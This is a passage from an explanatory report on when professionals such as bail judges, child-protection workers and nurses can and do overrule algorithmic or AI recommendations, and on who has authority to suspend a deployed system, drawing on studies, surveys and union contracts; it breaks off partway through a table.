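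We can't tell from Judge B's records whether the algorithm would have chosen a better 800 people to release than she did, because she jailed some of the people it would have released. But Judge A released everybody. Among the 800 of her defendants with the lowest risk scores, 96 (12%) missed court or were arrested. The two judges' defendants are alike, so the algorithm would have had about the same result with Judge B's.

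| Who picks the 800 people to release | Missed court or new arrest |
|---|---|
| Judge B | 128 |
| The algorithm | about 96 |
| A lottery | about 120 |

Judge B's choices led to about 32 more failures than the algorithm's would have, and 8 more than a lottery's. For a fair comparison, all three must release the same number of people, because otherwise a judge could look skilled just by jailing nearly everyone.

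Courts rarely have a judge who releases everybody, so researchers extrapolate. Suppose, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 90% have a failure rate of 11%, and judges who release 95% have a rate of 11.5%. A straight line through those points gives a failure rate of 12% for a judge who released them all.

### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this method to 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm gave points for facts such as a defendant's age and past convictions, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing, sometimes by setting bail that the defendant did not pay.

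About 90% of the judges had more misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among the defendants they released than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate. An estimated 69% did worse than a lottery, though that figure is quite uncertain (standard error of 14 percentage points). On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

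The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. The defendants they detained were therefore, if anything, less risky than those they released.

The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only arrests for violent crimes, which matters because a judge might tolerate missed court dates in order to prevent violence. They were also similar when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The findings do depend on the extrapolation. But in a more cautious version, which extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best and worst for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

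However, the setting gave judges little chance to add information beyond the algorithm's inputs. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant or the lawyers, and the hearing usually lasted less than five minutes. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse, found the dialysis catheter because he examined his patient. A judge who reads the algorithm's inputs and a few extra notes has much less chance to discover something like that.

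### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and were not clearly more experienced. The only background trait that clearly distinguished them was that a smaller share had worked in law enforcement.

Both groups of judges treated the facts in the algorithm's score in much the same way, so the difference between them probably came from how they used other information. In a survey about when they set money bail, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. In their actual decisions, the weaker judges were also less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither was a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

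The weaker judges also overreacted to individual cases. After handling the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released unrelated defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over the next four shifts, while the better judges' release rates hardly changed.

A court that wanted to give discretion only to its best judges would struggle to identify them. Angelova and colleagues warn that most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rely on. Performance does seem to reflect skill and not just luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of the data predicted performance in the second half.

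Pressure to follow the algorithm may not help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to detain high-risk defendants, as the algorithm recommended, just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed. This is slightly surprising if most overrides are mistakes, though the change in judges' decisions was brief and concerned only recommendations to detain, so its effect on misconduct may have been too small to detect.

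Judges may also follow a recommendation without believing it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges got an explicit recommendation in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge may find it easier to defend releasing someone who later commits a crime if the algorithm recommended release.

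### Hiring managers

Firms that test job applicants also have to decide how much freedom managers should have to overrule the test. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who more often appeared to hire against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average. An earlier version of the paper, which used the test's introduction at different times across 131 locations, reports that testing made new workers stay about 15% longer.

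Comparing managers in this way avoids guessing how rejected applicants would have done. But managers aren't randomly assigned to workplaces. A manager who often overrules the test may run a workplace where workers quit for other reasons, or may care about something besides how long people stay. These jobs also require no licence or long training, so the result may not apply to decisions that draw on years of professional education.

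### Child-protection workers and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child-protection hotline decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. The first version labeled investigation as mandatory for the highest-risk cases, although a supervisor could waive the requirement.

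For more than a year, a technical fault gave the tool wrong data, often a zero where a family had a record. Most of the resulting scores were close to correct, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared workers' decisions with the scores they should have seen.

Workers often noticed when a score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. After investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second.

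They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. They investigated 66% of the families that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled that way only because of the fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers coped because they could look up the records behind the score, knew what the caller had said, and had learned the job before the tool existed. A new worker who had always had the score might not do as well, which would be another example of the never-skilling problem.

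The study shows that people can catch bad data, but not that they can improve on a score that works properly, because it measured their decisions against the algorithm's own corrected score. It may also overstate how well they did by a little. Some scores changed because records were updated as cases developed, so the "correct" score could include information nobody had at the time of the call.

### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

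Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions itself. They assumed it would have investigated every family with a score of 15 or more:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11 |
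| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

Workers overruled the tool in both directions and for both groups. Many said it gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services and too little to the report at hand. In one case the score was 20, but the child was already in custody, so the worker saw no use in an investigation.

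A smaller gap isn't necessarily better, since workers could have missed some Black children who needed help. By the tool's own standard, the workers were less accurate. Their decisions matched later foster care placements and repeat reports 46.5% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the tool alone.

That is weak evidence against the workers, because of a problem called selective labels. When they ignored a high score and did not investigate, nobody could learn whether an investigation would have led to foster care. The workers were also judging whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted events up to two years away.

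The tool may have reduced the workers' own disparities as well. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared referrals before and after the tool was introduced. They estimate that it narrowed the racial gap in investigations by about 3 percentage points and the gap in removals from home by 1.7 points, or almost half.

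These effects were concentrated among high-risk families, where the default was to investigate and ignoring the tool required a supervisor's approval. So workers' freedom to disagree may have helped with some families, while limiting that freedom may have helped with others. Two of the three researchers lead a research programme on such tools. Cheng and colleagues also caution that other policies changed around the same time.

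### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence that professionals can add to an algorithm comes from a trial in a large Colorado county. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) followed 4,681 children whose families were reported to child protection between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers discussed each report. For about half of the households, chosen at random, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal from home.

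Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated the family. This avoids much of the selective labels problem. Children whose teams had the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm also fell, but only by 0.05 standard deviations, and the drop was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

The teams investigated about as many families as before, and no more of those with high scores, so they did not achieve this by simply following the score. They made better choices about which families to investigate. Investigators found injuries in 6% of the children they visited when teams had no score, and in about 11% when teams had it.

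The likely explanation is that the score summarised a family's history, which left the team more time to discuss the new allegation. The algorithm had no access to that allegation. Meeting notes support this explanation, since teams with the score more often discussed custody and recent changes. The benefits also came almost entirely from complicated cases.

Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate comes from modelling, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided. The trial also randomised access to the score, not the freedom to overrule it, so it can't show how much any particular override helped.

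### Sepsis alerts

Hospital records of what clinicians do with alerts are easy to misread. TREWS, a sepsis alert developed by Johns Hopkins and the company Bayesian Health, flagged nearly 32,000 cases at five hospitals over two years. Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that clinicians evaluated nearly 90% of the alerts and confirmed 38% as sepsis. Among patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner than the rest.

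The two-hour difference could have arisen even if acting on the alert saved no time. Suppose that half of the patients with sepsis looked obviously ill. Their doctors already suspected sepsis, so they confirmed the alert quickly and would have ordered antibiotics after one hour without it. The other patients had vague symptoms, so their doctors were slow to confirm the alert and took three hours to order antibiotics.

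The researchers adjusted for how patients presented and how severe their illness was, which should remove some of this bias. They could not adjust for everything a doctor notices at the bedside, or for how busy the doctor was. A busy doctor may be slow both to respond to the alert and to give antibiotics.

The comparison is even weaker evidence about overrides. It included only patients who turned out to have sepsis, so every dismissal in it was a mistake. It left out doctors who correctly dismissed alerts for patients without sepsis and spared those patients needless treatment. The slower group also mixed dismissed alerts with those that clinicians confirmed late or never addressed.

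A hospital could learn more by randomly withholding some alerts, if it considered this safe, and comparing all patients in the two groups to see whether the alert helped overall. Independent experts would also have to review the overrides case by case to judge them, as in the Kenyan trial, though even that cannot show how many patients were worse off because of a bad override.

Research on medical guidelines offers a rough comparison, because a doctor who departs from a guideline, like one who overrules AI, must judge whether the patient really is an exception. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which most departures from the guidelines had no measurable justification. Many physicians' decisions were no better than random. Another study found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than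 other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

### When do overrides help?

Overrides seem to help most when the professional knows something important that the algorithm doesn't. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, while the bail judges had little besides a report. Angelova and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless they had contextual information. But extra information helps only those who can tell what matters. The weaker bail judges had the same reports as the better ones but gave too much weight to a missing telephone number.

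Professionals can also help when a system has a fault they can see. The Allegheny workers, for example, could compare a low score with a thick case file. A nurse can't make a similar check if the software shows only an alert and not the readings behind it.

Feedback probably also matters, although none of these studies tested this. Nobody told the Allegheny screeners what happened to the families they had assessed, which Rittenhouse and colleagues say left them little opportunity to improve. Bail judges rarely handle the case when someone they released is arrested again, and they can never learn whether a person they jailed would have been harmless. By contrast, a doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert may find out within days whether the patient had sepsis.

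Nearly all of this evidence predates current AI. The bail algorithm was a simple points system, the Colorado tool was a regression model, and the Allegheny data on overrides end in 2018. The Kenyan trial is the only one of these field studies to use a language model. A current model could read the caller's allegation or the notes on a defendant, which would reduce some of the professional's advantage. It could also give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer, which may make the error harder to catch than a mistakenly low score for someone with a long case file.

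## Who may overrule an AI recommendation in practice?

A bail judge can overrule a risk score by making a different order, but a nurse who thinks an AI alert is wrong often has to persuade someone else first. UC Davis, Kaiser and St. Rose all say that AI leaves decisions to their staff. But permission to overrule the AI is of little use to a nurse who doesn't know she has it, has no time to use it, or expects punishment if she is wrong.

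### A disputed alert at UC Davis

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis, once got an alert that a patient had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong, because she thought the algorithm had not taken his leukaemia into account. *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports her saying that nurses had to follow a protocol after a sepsis alert. She needed a physician's approval to depart from it, and could face disciplinary action if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood for testing, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test was negative.

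UC Davis describes the rules differently. It told the Journal that it recommends steps such as drawing blood after a sepsis alert but does not require them. It said nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care", and that a nurse who feels strongly that a step makes no sense for her patient should use her clinical judgment and contact the physician.

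In both accounts, a nurse who objects calls a physician, but the accounts differ on whether she has to wait for the answer. If the hospital is right, Beebe had more freedom than she thought, and the hospital had not made this clear even to an experienced nurse who represented her union.

The alert may have been reasonable even though the test was negative. As the earlier sepsis example showed, flagged patients can be worth checking even when most alerts are false. A blood test also carries much less risk than the fluids that Adam Hart refused to give. The case therefore shows more clearly who had authority than whose clinical judgment was better.

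### Four conditions for effective oversight

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argued in a 2026 commentary that involving a clinician is not enough to make oversight meaningful. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists their four conditions: the clinician must understand the system, have enough time to check its output, have the authority to dispute its advice, and be able in practice to step in.

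Beebe knew her patient but didn't know what had triggered the alert. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she told the Journal. If the alert had shown that the trigger was an abnormal white blood cell count, she could have explained to a physician that leukaemia often causes abnormal counts. Without that information, she could only say that she suspected a mistake.

Nurses may also have complied because it was faster. Sepsis protocols are meant to make staff act fast, and drawing blood can take less time than finding a physician, explaining the objection and waiting for a decision. A nurse with several other patients might draw the blood even if nobody would have punished her for not doing so.

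Beebe and the hospital disagree about her authority, but even clear authority to object would not have let her decide what happened next. She could have refused to draw the blood, but a colleague could then have drawn it. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a study that used the discharge of newborn babies as its test case, found that people who recognised a concern, recorded it or passed it on did not necessarily control the final decision.

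The four conditions help explain why a right to override exists only on paper, but they come from an argument about what oversight requires, and there is little evidence on how much meeting them helps patients. *From model failure to system harm*, which adopts the same conditions, says the next question for researchers is whether putting such governance into practice reduces harm.

### How a score becomes an order

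Hospitals turn a sepsis score, which is only an estimate, into an order in several steps. The hospital sets the minimum score that triggers an alert, then attaches a protocol that lists what staff should do for any patient with that alert. The protocol assigns some of those tasks to the nurse, and a charge nurse may check that she does them. A nurse who objects to the estimate is therefore also departing from hospital policy, in what may be an emergency.

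A physician can usually depart from the protocol by ordering something else, but a nurse, like Hart, can only decline a step and ask a prescriber to order a different one. A nurse may therefore have to argue with two colleagues over a wrong alert that a physician could deal with in a minute at the computer.

The American Nurses Association wants nurses to be the final authority in all care decisions, according to HIT Consultant. That is hard to reconcile with laws that reserve prescribing for other professions. UC Davis's statement that the ultimate authority "resides with the human physicians and nurses" leaves open what happens when the two disagree. When discussing whom to consult in building AI tools, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Scientific American that in such a case he would "believe the nurse, because they know what's really happening". His advice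 doesn't change who can sign an order.

Possible penalties also push nurses to follow alerts. According to Beebe, a nurse who ignores a true alert could face discipline, while the protocol protects a nurse who follows a false one. Even a nurse who is 95% sure that an alert is false might follow it. Clinicians warned the Journal that staff who face penalties for overriding an algorithm will rely on it more. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at Sparrow Hospital in Michigan, has noticed newer nurses trusting algorithms over their own observations, though this is one trainer's impression.

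Hospitals can set up an AI alert to prompt clinicians to use their own judgment. CONCERN, a system from Columbia University, tracks how often nurses check on a patient and picks up notes such as "seems off", which tend to precede deterioration. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, when CONCERN rates a patient as at risk, it prompts the nurse to work out what is wrong. Nurses there were hesitant at first, and hospital leaders assured them that the tool was meant to support their judgment. Patricia Dykes, a research director at the hospital, argues that AI used in this way can increase nurses' autonomy. Early results suggest that CONCERN warns of deterioration 5 to 26 hours sooner than traditional methods, but they do not show whether nurses feel freer to disagree with it.

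### How many nurses say they cannot override AI?

In a 2024 survey of 2,300 members by National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, 29% said they could not override AI with their own clinical judgment, according to Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*. The same article reports that 48% said automated reports did not match their own assessments, but Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026) explains that this figure covers only the 12% of members whose shift handoffs used AI, which would make the 48% about 130 people. The 29% is probably also a share of a smaller group than all 2,300, perhaps the users of one kind of tool.

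In a survey reported by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses in facilities where software predicts patients' outcomes, risks of complications and discharge needs said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgment. This does not mean they had to follow the scores. A nurse who cannot change a "high risk" label may still be free to decide that her patient is fine.

An earlier survey by the union asked more directly about permission. Of 1,042 registered nurses, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices that they believed were against patients' interests. That is about 250 nurses, and they described their freedom to override the algorithm as follows:

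| Could the nurse override it? | Share of the roughly 250 nurses |
|---|---|
| Yes | 17% |
| Only with a physician's or supervisor's permission | 34% |
| No | 31% |

The remaining 18% gave some other answer or none. About two thirds of the group, or about 16% of everyone surveyed, therefore could not override the algorithm on their own.

National Nurses United has an interest in these results because it bargains with hospitals over AI and called for an immediate pause on its use in health care when it released the 2024 findings. Members who had bad experiences with AI may also have been more likely to answer. The surveys record what nurses think they are allowed to do, which can differ from the hospital's official rule, as it did at UC Davis. What nurses believe may matter more for patients than the official rule, because nurses act on their beliefs.

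Wells and Park describe a similar lack of control in their November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose day is a composite of real nurses' experiences. She has to work a shift she had asked not to work, because all week she could not find anyone who could override the AI scheduling system. During the shift she uses at least eight kinds of AI and spends much of her time correcting their output.

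A composite character can show how such problems might build up over a shift, but not how often they occur. Wells and Park drew their inventory of tools from focus groups, industry sources and news reports. They cite the union's 2024 survey and Scientific American's article for their finding that hospitals often give nurses no guidance about who is responsible for AI errors. Their report therefore does not independently confirm what the union found on that point.

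### What the New York contracts protect

Nurses at three of New York City's largest private hospital systems won their first contract terms on AI after going on strike in January 2026. About 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified their contracts on 11 February (Marcelo and Peltz, 2026, *New York nurses union wins 12% raise, AI safeguards*). About 4,200 at NewYork-Presbyterian settled later. Including those at other hospitals that settled, the new contracts cover more than 20,000 nurses at 12 private hospitals, according to their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA).

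Under Montefiore's contract, the hospital will not require nurses to use AI that would "conflict with or override the reasonable clinical decision making of Employees". At NewYork-Presbyterian, a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation may use her own clinical judgment, according to *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital* (Schreiber, 2026), an article on a socialist website hostile to the union's leadership.

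A clause like Montefiore's would have given Beebe a better argument, but it might not have settled her dispute. Her hospital could have replied that it required a blood test, not the use of AI, because a protocol written by people called for the test. The clause also protects only "reasonable" decisions, so a nurse who ignores an alert still risks a dispute about whether her decision was reasonable. It also doesn't expand what the law allows her to do if a physician agrees with the alert and orders the test, because she would then be disagreeing with the physician.

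These clauses mainly provide authority, one of the four conditions. Their published wording does not guarantee nurses an explanation of each alert or extra time to check it.

The contracts also offer weak protection for jobs. If AI "directly causes a diminishment" in the number of employees at NewYork-Presbyterian, management and the union must "meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts". Schreiber objects that this guarantees only a discussion. Montefiore's slightly broader version also requires a meeting if AI interferes with nurses' ability to care for patients, and its reported wording omits "directly".

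### How enforcement works

A union enforces a contract by filing a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken it. If the two sides can't settle, an arbitrator may decide, and the losing side may then challenge the award in court. This process can be slow. In February 2026, an arbitrator awarded nearly $400,000 to NewYork-Presbyterian nurses who had worked short-staffed in 2023 and 2024. Schreiber reports that the hospital appealed and would not pay in the meantime. In July, a court upheld a $275,000 understaffing award against the same hospital system, according to Human Resources Director's *Court affirms $275,000 nurse understaffing award against New York-Presbyterian* (2026).

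In staffing cases, an arbitrator can compare the number of nurses on a shift with the number the contract required. It is harder to decide whether a nurse's clinical decision was reasonable, or whether a job was lost because of AI.

Montefiore's nurses are already invoking the job clause. The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026) reports that the hospital sent a letter on 28 May eliminating the positions of 12 utilization review nurses from 12 July. The union says AI-powered software from Datavant is replacing them and that Montefiore broke the contract by giving notice without first meeting to discuss how to avoid the layoffs. The nurses can use their seniority to claim other jobs at the hospital, though some are retiring instead.

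Montefiore denies replacing the nurses with Datavant. Its spokesman Joe Solmonese told The Real News Network that the union's claims were "inaccurate and misleading". The hospital told the Bronx Times (*Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*) that the tool was a "nonclinical program" that helps with paperwork. According to Jacobin, Montefiore's executives also say they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the AI clause may not apply.

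Under that last argument, a hospital could avoid the clause by not asking how a contractor's software works. The clause would then protect nurses least when the hospital outsources their work. A future contract could fix this by requiring the hospital to find out how the software works and tell the union.

Utilization review seems to require clinical judgment, at least in complicated cases. NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) says the nurses who do it read patients' charts and make the case to insurers for the care that doctors order. Jacobin's description makes the work sound more administrative: making sure that hospitals code treatment correctly so that insurance will cover it. Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, asked the hospital to "keep a licensed nurse on the final review".

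The nurses have since filed a second grievance because they suspect that managers are doing some of the work meant for Datavant. If they are right, they may have a stronger claim that the hospital took work from union members but a weaker claim that AI replaced them. Neither grievance tests the clause about clinical disagreement, and no ruling on either had been reported by early December 2026.

### Rights before a tool arrives

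Other nurses' unions have sought a role before a hospital starts using a tool. Maxim Topaz, a nurse and professor at Columbia University, told Interlochen Public Radio's *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital* (2026) that managers often choose the technology and hand it down to the nurses who will use it. Unions and news reports describe the following rights:

| Hospital | Before a tool comes into use | When a nurse disagrees with it |
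|---|---|---|
| Montefiore, New York | – | The hospital will not require AI that overrides reasonable clinical decisions |
| NewYork-Presbyterian, New York | – | The nurse may use her own judgment |
| Mission, North Carolina | The union must approve AI | – |
| South Shore, New York | Nurses may review AI and make recommendations | – |
| Maimonides, New York | The hospital must consult nurses | – |

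A dash means that the published accounts mention no such right, although the full contract may contain one.

Mission's nurses appear to have the strongest right in the table. National Nurses United says the AI protections they added to their 2024 contract prevent the hospital from using AI without union approval. But the union was more cautious about new contracts at 17 hospitals belonging to Mission's owner, HCA Healthcare. Awesome Capital's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* (2024) reports the union as saying that these contracts ensure nurses "have a say in the implementation of new technology", which is much weaker than a veto. Mission did not respond to Healthcare Brew's request for comment.

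Nurses at Munson Hospital in Michigan reached a tentative agreement in June 2026 that their union said included guardrails on AI. The two sides had not yet published the terms, so it was unclear whether nurses had gained a right to approve tools, a right to override them or only a promise of discussions. Munson had not yet bought any AI note-taking or diagnostic tools for nurses, which may have made the talks easier because the hospital had no existing product to defend. Jenn Standfest, the hospital's chief nursing officer, said AI could reduce paperwork and support clinical decisions, but that the hospital wanted to honour its clinicians' experience and use technology "where it makes sense".

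James Walker, a nurse on Munson's bargaining committee, gave an example of what nurses want to prevent. If a blood pressure cuff is on incorrectly and software pulls in the reading without a check by a nurse in the room, who can see the cuff, the wrong number could lead to a wrong decision.

A right to be consulted can be useful even without a veto. Under the contract at Maimonides, an AI-powered thermometer had to start as a trial. The nurses' union, NYSNA, says that the device gave the same temperature for 30 intensive care patients, and that nurses who checked with ordinary thermometers found several had high fevers. Nurses can easily verify a fault like that, but a subtle bias in a sepsis score would be much harder to find in a short trial.

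Consultation does not guarantee that a hospital will listen. Beebe used her contractual right to request a formal discussion before UC Davis introduced BioButton. She says leaders had few clear answers, and the pilot went ahead. Kaiser Permanente's 2025 agreement with a group of unions goes further and is the first comprehensive effort of its kind by a major healthcare employer, according to MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026).

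Even nurses who can veto unreliable tools, as Mission's apparently can, still need a right to override the ones they approve.

### When an insurer overrules the doctor

Physicians can usually overrule a hospital's AI but have much less power over an insurer's. A doctor can still order a treatment that the insurer refuses to pay for. But a patient who can't afford the treatment may go without it, so the refusal can have the same effect as overruling the doctor.

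In January 2026, Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In the pilot, private companies use AI to help review whether Medicare should cover certain services, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Doctors can ask for approval in advance. If they don't, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent.

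Medicare tells critics that licensed clinicians, not machines, make any decision to refuse coverage, and that it monitors the companies and can penalise them for improper denials. But the clinicians in the pilot work for companies that earn more when Medicare pays for less. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of research on AI in nursing, argues that reviewers need independence, as well as adequate time and information, to exercise effective control. It is unclear whether the penalties outweigh the companies' incentive to refuse coverage.

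California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, sets a similar requirement. AI may not deny, delay or change care on the grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history. Insurers can still use AI to sort and approve requests. Treating approvals differently makes sense, because a wrong approval wastes money while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. The law covers only state-regulated health plans and insurers.

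The law gives authority to a qualified person but sets no minimum time for the review. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months using a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine tests. It also said that the reviews took place only after patients had received care, so they did not deny anyone treatment.

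If Cigna is right, the system did less harm than a refusal in advance would have, although patients could still face bills. But nobody can read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, whatever kind of software selected the claim. According to the scoping review of AI in nursing, a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not show that the signer had any real control. Regulators could test for that control by recording how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they reject the software's suggestion, then having independent clinicians check a sample of the denials.

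## Who may stop or suspend a deployed system?

If a review of an insurer's denials showed that its AI was doing harm, someone would still need the authority to switch it off. At the University of Michigan and UC Davis Health, nurses were the first to object to an AI system, and a committee or the hospital's leaders decided whether to keep it. Both hospitals eventually stopped using the system. Many other hospitals may have no clear plan for stopping one.

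### Michigan switches off its sepsis alerts

Michigan's hospital used Epic's sepsis model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 that is meant to be the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The hospital set its alerts to go off at a score of 6, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

When the hospital began admitting patients with COVID-19 in spring 2020, nurses reported that sepsis alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable" (University of Michigan IHPI, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). The hospital's committee for governing clinical AI, headed by the physician and researcher Karandeep Singh, switched the alerts off in April, between three and four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived. The committee acted on the nurses' reports, and the published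 accounts mention no measurement of the model's accuracy at the time.

Singh and others later explained the decision in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). The letter describes what happened as an extreme case of *dataset shift*, in which a model does worse because the data it is used on differ from the data it was trained on. COVID-19 causes fevers without bacterial sepsis, so the relationship between the two had changed since Epic built the model.

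### Were the alerts wrong?

The letter calls the alerts spurious, but there is surprisingly little evidence on whether they were. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts that the model would produce at Michigan's threshold, with at most one per patient per day. The hospitals belonged to four health systems, including Michigan's:

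| All 24 hospitals together | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which kept many healthier people away. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only to 14% (953 of 6,634). The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, the model misreading COVID-19, or both. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot separate these causes.

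More than a quarter of the patients in hospital during the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. An alert could therefore correctly identify a patient who was getting worse and still prompt the wrong treatment, because many hospitals designed their sepsis protocols for bacterial infections.

Pausing the alerts was probably reasonable either way, because nurses who get more alerts than they can check will miss some true ones, and a hospital can switch alerts back on. But the pause may have delayed treatment for some patients with sepsis. Neither the letter nor the study estimates the harm from any delay or reports whether the alerts resumed.

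Michigan could also have raised the threshold, which would have meant fewer alerts but more missed patients. Epic leaves that choice to its customers. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic told Healthcare IT News that each health system needs to set thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

The model also missed many sepsis cases, a serious fault that the nurses' complaints did not reveal. In an evaluation of 38,455 pre-pandemic hospital stays at Michigan, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Epic replied that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. A nurse who examines a patient can often tell that an alert is false, but when the model misses a case, she gets no alert. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, clinicians see alerts one patient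 at a time and so cannot judge how well a model works across a population.

### UC Davis drops the BioButton

UC Davis Health introduced the BioButton in its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023 and called it "transformational". The sensor continuously tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Scientific American reports that nurses had doubts before it arrived and asked how well it would work on different body types and how quickly they would have to respond to its alerts.

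Hospital leaders told them that the device could help detect haemorrhagic strokes (bleeding in the brain) early. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who had requested the formal discussion, disagreed. She argued that a stroke changes heart rate, temperature and breathing only at a late stage. The device did not measure earlier signs, which include slurred speech, poor balance and being hard to wake.

During the pilot, the device alerted nurses that vital signs had changed but gave no specifics, and Beebe often found nothing wrong. After about a year, UC Davis decided not to adopt the device. Scientific American does not name the person or committee that decided.

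The hospital had used the BioButton alongside its existing monitors, so it could compare the two. Both the hospital and Beebe say the device added little, but neither gave figures.

The nurses at UC Davis had good reasons for doubt, but a pilot was a fair way to find out whether they were right. It did mean that they spent a year following up on vague alerts.

Running the BioButton as a pilot also made it easier to stop. The old monitors were still in place, so dropping the device left no gap in patients' care, and anyone who wanted to keep it had to show that it was worth keeping. At Michigan the sepsis alerts were already routine, so someone had to make the case for switching them off. A hospital that starts each tool as a pilot with a fixed end date can stop using it by letting the pilot end.

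### Who can see a problem, and who can act on it?

Five groups could have some authority to stop a system, and each has different information:

| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontline staff | Outputs that don't fit the patient in front of them | Report the problem and override single cases |
| The tool's named owner | Monitoring results and safety reports for that tool | Carry out the plan agreed before launch, which may include a pause |
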